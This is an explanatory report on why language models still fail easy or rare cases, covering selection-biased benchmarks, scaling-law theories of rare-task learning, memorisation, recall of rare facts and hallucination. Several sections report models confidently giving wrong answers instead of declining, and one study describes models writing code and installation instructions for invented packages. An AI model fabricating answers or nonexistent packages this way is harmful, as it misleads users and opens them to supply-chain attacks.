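The smallest models also had trouble with simple procedures on text, producing 111 of the 132 failures of this kind. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

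Claude Fable 5.2, the AI judge that assigned these causes, read only one failed answer from each model on each question. The second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors (72%). Both judges were also among the models tested.

People did best on the kind of question that models did worst on, and vice versa. On the 315 original questions, people scored highest on the visual ones (84% correct) and lowest on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). On the final set, models scored highest on the mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and lowest on the visual ones (83%). The two question sets differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

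### More reasoning helps with rules, not with pictures

More reasoning effort should reduce errors that come from answering too hastily. It helps much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort added 28.5 points on questions about obeying constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in images.

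The effect of reasoning effort also varies between models. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same overall at low effort (86.8%) as at its highest setting (85.8%). Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14 points on visual questions when it reasoned at length, though part of that drop could be chance because there were only 51 families of visual questions.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, more effort raised family pass^4 from 74.3% to 92.4% but left pass@4 at 97.9%. The extra text removed intermittent errors but few consistent ones, the same pattern as between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation by writing out the steps, but if it has misread the picture, further text starts from the same misreading.

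### Questions that somebody chose because models failed them

These scores are not everyday failure rates, because every question was included in the test after some model had failed it. Suppose older models fail 200 out of 10,000 easy questions, and testers build an exam from those 200. A new model that fails 20 of them would have an error rate of 10% on the exam. If it answered the other 9,800 correctly, its error rate on all 10,000 would be 0.2%.

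The bias can also favor a new model. It may have weak spots among the 9,800 questions that the older models answered correctly, which the exam leaves out. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so the exam mainly measures how well new models handle the weak spots of old ones.

The filter is looser than it may sound, though. Five models with four tries each make 20 tries, and a single wrong answer was enough. If every model has a 5% chance of getting a question wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is:

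1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Many questions that models nearly always answer correctly could therefore get into the test. GPT-5.5, one of the five models on the panel, still answered correctly on 84.5% of tries on the finished test. Its family pass^4 was 51.7%. The filter may have lowered that score, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the panel, scored only slightly higher, at 54.2%. The large gain since then is therefore probably not just due to how the testers picked the questions.

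Future versions may be even more selective. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Choosing tasks this way helps find weak spots, but it makes the scores even less representative of how often models fail in everyday use.

### A random sample of picture questions

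A fairer estimate needs questions that weren't chosen because models failed them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by drawing 96 questions at random from each of ten existing collections of questions about images. It reduced each question to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One hundred people answered online, and 20 models answered the same 960 questions.

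People who read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked got 81.0% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 93.5%, and five other models also beat the human score. When people saw the picture for only 80 milliseconds, before reading the question, they scored 66.9%, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. Comparing models with people on such questions therefore means little unless you know how the people took the test.

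Even the 81.0% may understate how well people can do. Three of the ten collections supplied 76% of the questions that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong. These collections include questions about small details in large photographs, and the participants couldn't zoom in.

The more useful figure for easy questions is the error rate on those that most people had answered correctly, which was about 3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (28 of 960). Since a guess between two answers is right half the time, the model may not have known the answer to about twice that many. The same model got 13% of its answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but the tests differ in too many other ways to tell how much of it is due to selection.

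At least 85% of people agreed on the right answer to 518 of the questions. Of these, 261 were solved by all eleven of the stronger models tested, and only two were failed by nine or more. So some models still fail easy questions that nobody selected for that purpose, but nearly all models rarely fail the same one. The shared failures in Humanity's First Exam may partly reflect its selection of difficult items. Some of the eleven models are also old and fairly weak, which would spread the errors across more questions.

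Random sampling removed only one source of selection bias, because the ten collections don't represent what people ask. MMVP, for example, was built by looking for pictures that models misread.

### Trick questions that models have learned to answer

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, shows how quickly an apparent weakness can disappear. The questions involve everyday physics, social situations and traps in the wording. They were designed to be easy for people but hard for the models of the time, according to *SimpleBench*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Nine people scored 83.7%, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%.

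By November 2025 the top score on SimpleBench was 76.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and the website Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. SimpleBench's makers have crossed out the statement on their home page that people outperform every model they tested.

A three-point lead over nine people doesn't prove much, especially as those nine answered only some of the questions. The doubling of the models' score is far too large to be a sampling effect. But the score is an average over five runs, which doesn't separate consistent from intermittent errors, so the increase isn't evidence that the models are reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged a very similar 85.7% on Humanity's First Exam, but its family pass^4 there was only 49.7%.

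### Is any range of easy questions free of errors?

In a 2024 *Nature* study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks that ranged from very easy to very hard, such as adding numbers and solving anagrams. Larger models got more answers right, and questions that were easier for people were also easier for models. But there was still no range of easy questions on which people could count on the larger models to make no mistakes. These models, which had more training in following instructions, also tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had often avoided.

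That last finding still seems to hold. In Humanity's First Exam, the models declined to commit to an answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models at least expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers this way, so it isn't clear whether doubt from an Anthropic model is a useful sign that its answer is wrong.

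The finding about easy questions now needs qualifying. GPT-6.2 Astra gave only one wrong answer in 960 tries on mathematical and rule-following questions that earlier models had failed, which corresponds to a family pass^4 of 98.3%. If the tries were independent, one error in 960 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, but they were repeats of only 160 questions, so the uncertainty is larger. The result also depends on letting the model reason, since its score on the same questions fell to 57.2% at low effort.

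Its nine failed families were all of other kinds: five visual, two spatial, and two that test reasoning and language.

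## Why does training learn rare cases last?

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all training examples. A case that makes up one example in a million hardly affects that average, which alone would make it slow to learn. Two accounts from May 2026 start from scaling laws and make stronger claims. According to one, a small model may never learn some rare cases, however long it trains. According to the other, a case 100 times rarer can take 10,000 times as long to learn.

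### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its error on each token, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described their average loss with this formula:

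L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation on only 300 billion tokens.

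A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that the original fit of the formula disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it again to their results on a collection of web text, with equal exponents for size and data:

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353

For a model so large that the second term hardly matters, this gives:

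| Training tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 2.87 |
| 10 billion | 0.44 | 2.31 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 2.07 |
| 1 trillion | 0.09 | 1.96 |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the loss above the floor by about 2.25.

The formula also implies that a larger model can reach a loss that a smaller one can't reach with any amount of data, because unlimited data removes the third term but leaves the second. For a given computing budget, the loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, so a model trained this way has an excess loss of twice its second term. It will still have a lower loss than a smaller model trained on unlimited data if it is more than about seven times as large (2^(1/0.353) ≈ 7.1).

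Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) open *Why Larger Models Learn More* with a version of this argument, but acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. The formula also describes only the average loss, not what the larger model has learned that the smaller one hasn't.

### Room for the most useful features

To find out, Huang and colleagues built an artificial problem that they could solve exactly. A small network has to learn a mixture of tasks, some common and some rare. Each task has a number of features, which are patterns in the input that the network has to track to get the answer right. A feature's strength is how much of the task's error disappears once the network learns it. A network of width N has room for N features. Huang and colleagues proved that the average loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

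utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 ≈ 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 ≈ 0.106 |
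| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 ≈ 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task. Replacing the fourth with the rare task's first feature would raise the network's average loss by about 0.009. More data won't change this, because the new data contains the two tasks in the same proportions. The same network would learn four of the rare task's features if it trained only on that task.

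A network with room for five features learns the first feature of the rare task, which removes about 61% of the error on that task. The task's second feature ranks tenth, so the network has no room for it. If the rare task made up only 0.05% of the examples, its first feature would rank 45th, so in this example a task that is 100 times rarer needs nine times as much room. Adding rare examples can avoid the need for a larger network. Raising the rare task's share from 5% to 6% moves its first feature up to fourth place, and the smaller network then learns it.

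When a network learns a task depends on the task's complexity as well as its frequency. The error on a complex task is spread over many weak features, so a network may learn a simple rare task before it finishes a complicated common one. By the same formula, learning to resist adversarial perturbations has a utility close to zero for a model of any size, because ordinary data almost never contains them.

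Huang and colleagues checked the ranking by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks. The loss on each task closely matched the prediction. Tasks that the networks hadn't fit after 100,000 training steps still hadn't improved after a million.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking predicts what a network ends up with, but not how it holds on to a task that it sees only once in thousands of steps. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's setting is an angle, where 0° is ideal for the common task and 90° for the rare one. Each rare example pushes the angle up a little. Each common example then multiplies it by about (1 − 2η), where η is the size of a training step, so after G common examples the remaining share is:

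(1 − 2η)^G

If η is 0.01, 82% of the push from a rare example remains after 10 common examples, 13% after 100 and almost none after 1,000, so the next rare example has to move the neuron from its starting point again.

A wider network can use some neurons for the common tasks and still have others left over. Once it predicts the common tasks well, its error on them is small, so updates from common examples become weak and no longer overwrite what it has learned about the rare task.

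In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so the task's overall share of the training data stayed the same. Narrow networks lost what they had learned from each batch before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

### Rare tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixing in examples of an invented task at controlled frequencies. They assigned each of 100 random words a different number from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these words, followed by an answer word that indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that it was. The models trained on only half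 of the 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers used the other half to test whether they had worked out the order of the words or just memorised pairs.

When the task appeared 10 to 100 times in each batch of about 4.2 million tokens, models of all sizes learned it in much the same way, but the larger ones needed less data. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task, one size after another, while the larger ones kept improving. The larger models also did better for the same amount of computation. On a harder invented task, addition in which the sum starts again from 0 after 99, only the larger models learned the general rule, and only when examples were frequent.

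The spacing of examples also mattered, as models that received 100 examples at once every 100 batches learned the comparison task less well than models that received one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Huang and colleagues measured interference directly in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They calculated the cosine similarity between the update that would most improve the task and the update that came from ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, it was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text kept pushing these neurons back and forth along the direction that mattered for the task. In the model with a billion parameters, it was 0.00008 ± 0.02, or practically zero.

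These experiments are good evidence that a larger model can learn some rare tasks that a small model trained on the same data can't. They can't show how rare a task must be for the leading models of late 2026 to fail to learn it, since those models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested only two invented tasks and no models trained for unusually long. They consider interference one of several reasons why larger models learn more.

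### Why a case 100 times rarer may need 10,000 times more training

In Huang and colleagues' artificial problem, every input has one right answer, so updates from a task fade away once the model has learned it well. In real data, an input often has several right answers. A driver following a slow lorry can overtake or stay behind it, but a recording shows only one choice. A model that gives each option a 50% chance can't do any better, yet every new recording still pushes it towards one option or the other.

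Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an article for the driving-technology company Mobileye, calculate how much these pushes slow down the learning of rare cases:

1. Signal: a case that makes up a share p of the data appears about pT times in T training steps. Each time, it pushes the model in the same direction, so the total push is proportional to pT.
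2. Noise: common examples push the model in random directions. Random pushes partly cancel out, so their total grows only with √T. If the data has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. The total noise is therefore about √(T/d).
3. Ratio: dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td).
4. Threshold: to learn the case reliably, the model needs a ratio of at least about 1, which means that T must be at least about 1/(d × p²).

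Because p is squared, a case that is 100 times rarer takes 10,000 times as many steps to learn. With 1,000 dimensions, a case that occurs once in a million examples takes about a billion steps, during which it appears 1,000 times. A case that occurs once in 100 million takes about 10 trillion steps and appears about 100,000 times.

The square matters only for cases rarer than about 1/d. For a case that makes up 1% of the data, the formula gives 10 steps, but the case takes about 100 steps to appear even once.

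Next, suppose that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent α above 1. After T steps, the model has learned all cases up to a rank proportional to T^(1/(2α)). The rarer cases that it hasn't learned make up a share ε of all inputs:

ε ∝ T^(−(α−1)/(2α))

Halving ε takes 16 times as many steps if α is 2 and 1,024 times as many if α is 1.25. This multiplier grows without limit as α approaches 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an α of 2 typical of natural language, although the exponent for word frequencies is close to 1.

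The argument depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- The network has only one hidden layer.
- It trains by plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every parameter.
- Nine tenths of the examples are of a single common type, and a coin flip decides the right answer to each of them.
- The answers to the rare cases are unrelated, so learning one doesn't help with another.

The last assumption is particularly pessimistic. Misra and Mahowald's models, for example, learned something about a rare phrase from related common ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect that deeper networks would do even worse, but they report no experiments.

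Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a rival to purely end-to-end driving, in which one network learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, and the article ends with a link to the company's own method for avoiding the problem. This is a reason to want evidence from real driving systems before accepting the article's conclusions about them, though it doesn't make the derivation wrong.

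### Skills in order of frequency

An earlier theory predicts that rarity delays learning much less. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. If the frequencies of these skills follow a Zipf distribution and the model learns the most frequent ones first, the average loss falls smoothly, as in a scaling law, even though the model learns each skill suddenly. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency, so a skill that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to learn.

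They tested this on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution. In each puzzle, a network had to work out whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. It learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order from the most to the least frequent. The number of training steps needed to learn a puzzle was proportional to 1/p^0.81, where p is the puzzle's frequency, so a puzzle 100 times rarer took only about 42 times as many steps.

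This may be so far below 10,000 for at least two reasons. First, each puzzle has a single right answer, so common puzzles don't create the lasting noise in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument. Second, Michaud and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that even the 1/p rule only makes sense for plain gradient descent. Large language models also typically train with Adam or a variant of it, but they learn from text in which many next words are possible, so common cases can create lasting noise, as in Mobileye's calculation. Neither figure therefore carries over to them directly.

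The idea of separate skills is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues compared real language models of several sizes and found that predictions for most tokens improved gradually with size rather than in one jump. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but concede that learning may instead be smooth. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory treats skills as independent, though some may build on others. If so, a model might learn a fairly common skill late because that skill depends on a rarer one.

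### Three exponents for one scaling law

The two accounts from May 2026 cite the Chinchilla scaling law but quote very different exponents for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1. Huang and colleagues give 0.46 for model size and 0.51 for data. The refitted formula above uses 0.353 for both model size and data.

The exponent below 0.1 seems to be for the total loss, including the floor. In the table above, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens cuts the total loss from 2.87 to 2.31, an exponent of 0.09. The next tenfold increase gives an exponent of only 0.05. The loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.353 throughout. Michaud and colleagues quote a similarly low exponent of 0.076 for model size from an older scaling law, and measured 0.083 themselves.

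The choice of exponent greatly changes the forecast. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that, with an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error rate from 1% to 0.01% would take 10^20 times as much data. But an exponent for total loss can't be extended that far, because total loss can never drop below the floor. With an exponent of 0.353, cutting the loss above the floor to a hundredth takes about 470,000 times as much data. Both exponents come from models that predict text, so neither can be used to estimate how much data a self-driving car needs.

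Huang and colleagues' figures match a different result by Hoffmann and colleagues, who also estimated how to divide a growing computing budget C between model size and data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.46 to C^0.50, and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.50 to C^0.54, depending on the method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes such allocation exponents from loss exponents. The apparent mix-up matters little, because the argument that larger models can achieve what more data can't also works with 0.353, and the experiments don't depend on either figure.

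The uncertainty also affects a test by Michaud and colleagues. From their loss exponent of 0.083, they predicted that the skill of rank r should have a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.08. When they sorted a small language model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, the group sizes gave an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They count this as a rough match to 1.08, but a loss exponent of 0.353 would imply 1.35, which fits just as well.

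### Why a good learner has to memorise

If a kind of input appears only once in the training data, a model can't determine whether that example is typical, odd or mislabelled. Vitaly Feldman showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that ignoring such examples can make a model less accurate when the data has a long tail of rare cases. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise.

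Suppose 10,000 rare kinds of input together make up 10% of the data, and a model trains on 100,000 examples. Each kind appears once on average, and about 37% of them appear exactly once. If the model ignores these single examples and has no other way to find the answer, it will fail on all further inputs of those kinds, which make up 3.7% of its inputs. It can avoid many of these errors by memorising the single examples.

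The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Huang and colleagues see memorisation as a step towards understanding a rare task, because a model that memorises a few scattered examples can eventually learn the rule behind them.

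### Too little probability for rare sentences

Even a model that has memorised its training examples can misjudge new, rare ones. This is hard to measure in English, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

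The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model does this on average, but these models underestimated rare sentences more severely than common ones. Sentence length may explain part of this, since long sentences tend to be less probable and small errors on each word add up. One model's error fell to almost zero on both rare and common training sentences, but the gap between rare and common remained on new sentences.

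LeBrun and colleagues trained some models on 30 million sentences and found that more data reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off. Of two model sizes trained on the same million sentences, the larger did only slightly better, and the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

When LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens, the model gave many of the results too much probability. It gave too little to unusual but well-formed sentences, such as one about a pond full of Diet Coke. They found no sign that the missing probability had gone to common sentences instead.

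These models were tiny by 2026 standards, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the error. But limited capacity can't explain all of it. A medium-sized GPT-2 had generated the language, so another medium-sized GPT-2 could in principle have reproduced it exactly, but it did not learn to do so in training.

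## Do larger models get rare facts and rare tasks right?

Facts are a convenient test of whether size helps with rare cases, because researchers can count the training documents that mention each fact. Larger models recall many more rare facts than smaller ones, and the best models of 2026 recall most of the facts in recent tests. Models have improved less evenly at detecting when they lack the information to answer.

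### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

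The count is crude, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question. To check that the documents mattered, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all those they had counted for some of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full text, it did much worse on questions with many deleted documents and about the same on questions with only a few, because both models did badly on those.

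Accuracy on facts with fewer than 100 documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extending this line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people who could read the relevant text, though their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. The higher estimate is rough because it extends the line to a model more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model they tested, which was only about 300 times the size of the smallest. They also doubted that more data would help much, because the big text collections of the time mostly covered the same facts.

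### How many rare facts models recall in 2026

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models without search tools on 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each question has two published answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's birth date. A model fails completely if it gives neither answer or adds a wrong one. The Qwen3.5 family shows the effect of size:

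| Parameters | Both answers | One answer | Complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| 9 billion | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| 35 billion | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| 122 billion | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| 397 billion | 32% | 59% | 9% |

The best models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, failed completely on only 2–3% of questions. But many of these facts may be less rare than the choice of web pages suggests. Mother Teresa, for example, is well known, and Pan and colleagues kept only answers they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. Having two acceptable answers also makes complete failure easier to avoid.

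Even the best models still often leave out the less common version of a fact. Kimi-K3, which gave both versions most often, did so on only 52% of questions. Models gave both more often when more web pages supported the less common one.

A model may also have stored a fact that it can't recall when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as recalled if the model could usually answer all four of their questions about it without the article.

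GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26–34% of all facts. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for popular and rare facts (those from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages) were:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
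| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for the best models is now recall. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two were defined, because a model had to answer all four recall questions but could pass the storage test on either of two prompts. Rare facts were also more likely than popular ones to be missing altogether (5.5% against 0.5%). Still, this model stored but failed to recall far more rare facts than it was missing.

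In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common, partly because the larger models had stored more facts. Greater size therefore seems to help mainly by letting models store more facts, which reasoning then helps them recall.

Other evidence suggests that some knowledge is missing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined models' confident wrong answers. For obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer was not among the model's 100 most probable in 19–35% of cases, compared with less than 8.3% for common facts. This doesn't prove that the model never stored the fact, since the text of a Wikipedia article might still have led the model to produce it. But a model is very unlikely to give an answer that it ranks so low, and Badhe and colleagues point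 out that standard methods of choosing the next token often discard such improbable tokens.

*NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small model whose training text is public was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared often in that text as on questions whose answers appeared rarely.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model trained only to predict text will get some facts wrong whatever its size. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another.

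Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once.

1. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose subject appears only once, is 20%.
2. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also an estimate of how often the next statement will be about somebody new. If a fifth of the statements so far are about people who came up only once, many others probably haven't come up yet.
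3. When asked about a new person, the model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or say that it doesn't know.
4. Training rewards the model for imitating the text, which usually gives a date, so the model gives one too. It will therefore be wrong on about 20% of questions.

The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

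Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of statements, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. In the example, the error is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if the model is well calibrated. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 8%.

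These errors mostly concern people missing from the training text. The model can memorise birthdays that appear only once, and the number of such birthdays serves only to estimate how many others are missing. The formula contains no term for model size, so increasing it doesn't remove the limit. More text would help only if it lowered the singleton rate, which it may not do because new text also introduces new people.

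There are several objections to applying this to the models people use:

- The limit assumes that answers are random and unrelated. Many rare facts are partly predictable, as a surname may suggest a nationality.
- *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the limit becomes meaningless for a large enough training text unless you add an assumption about how probable the various facts are. The 2025 version avoids this difficulty for birthdays by assuming that each answer is equally likely to be any date.
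- Developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, and can teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept this, and call such errors inevitable only for base models, which have not had this further training.

They blame the remaining errors largely on how developers test models. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" earned no points, so a guess could only help. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

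### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law and medicine, and its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The scores that Artificial Analysis has published since then imply roughly these results:

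| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all answers that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The newer Claude model gave wrong answers half as often as the older one, but the share of questions it declined or got partly right was the same. When it didn't have the right answer, it was still more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. These developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the progress came from scale. The benchmark also doesn't sort its questions by how rare the facts are.

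Small models can also decline questions they can't answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest "hallucination rate", 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. It presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. New versions of a model don't always decline more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

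*DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 20 open-weight models of different sizes, each of which could use the results of a single search. Models with more parameters answered more questions correctly (a rank correlation of 0.60), but they were no better at declining questions they couldn't answer. That correlation was −0.24, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models.

### Impossible programs and invented packages

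Programmers often download packages of ready-made code from public registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name and publish harmful code under it. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil. Some asked for something that a known theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named an invented package, such as dotenv-vault-lite for JavaScript.

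The models often wrote code based on something false or nonexistent instead of pointing out the problem:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | All invented packages and features | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, complied with all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of these packages, dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip.

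The difference probably arises because a larger model can learn the well-known impossibilities from textbooks and websites, like any other fact. It can't read anywhere that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. It would have to infer this from never having seen the name, but it might never have seen the name of a real but obscure package either. Models found names with a visible flaw much easier, falling for a misspelled real name only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for an invented JavaScript package.

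The size groups also differ in ways other than size. Many of the small models are older, and Dasu and colleagues ran all those with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that may have made them less accurate. The closest comparison is between two OpenAI models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and 120B. Their rates were 30% and 26% on theoretical impossibilities, and 79% and 80% on invented packages and features. In this comparison, the benefit of larger size is small even for theoretical impossibilities.

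MiniMax-M3, a model with 428 billion parameters, did much better on invented packages, complying with 50% of the requests for JavaScript and Rust packages. It reasoned at great length, and on 28 of 361 prompts it used up its allowance without giving an answer. The study included no closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, which may do better.

### Rare versions of common tasks

A model can also carry out the common version of a procedure and still fail on a rare one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of two is rare. GPT-4 decoded the common shift far better than the rare one, even though the procedure is the same.

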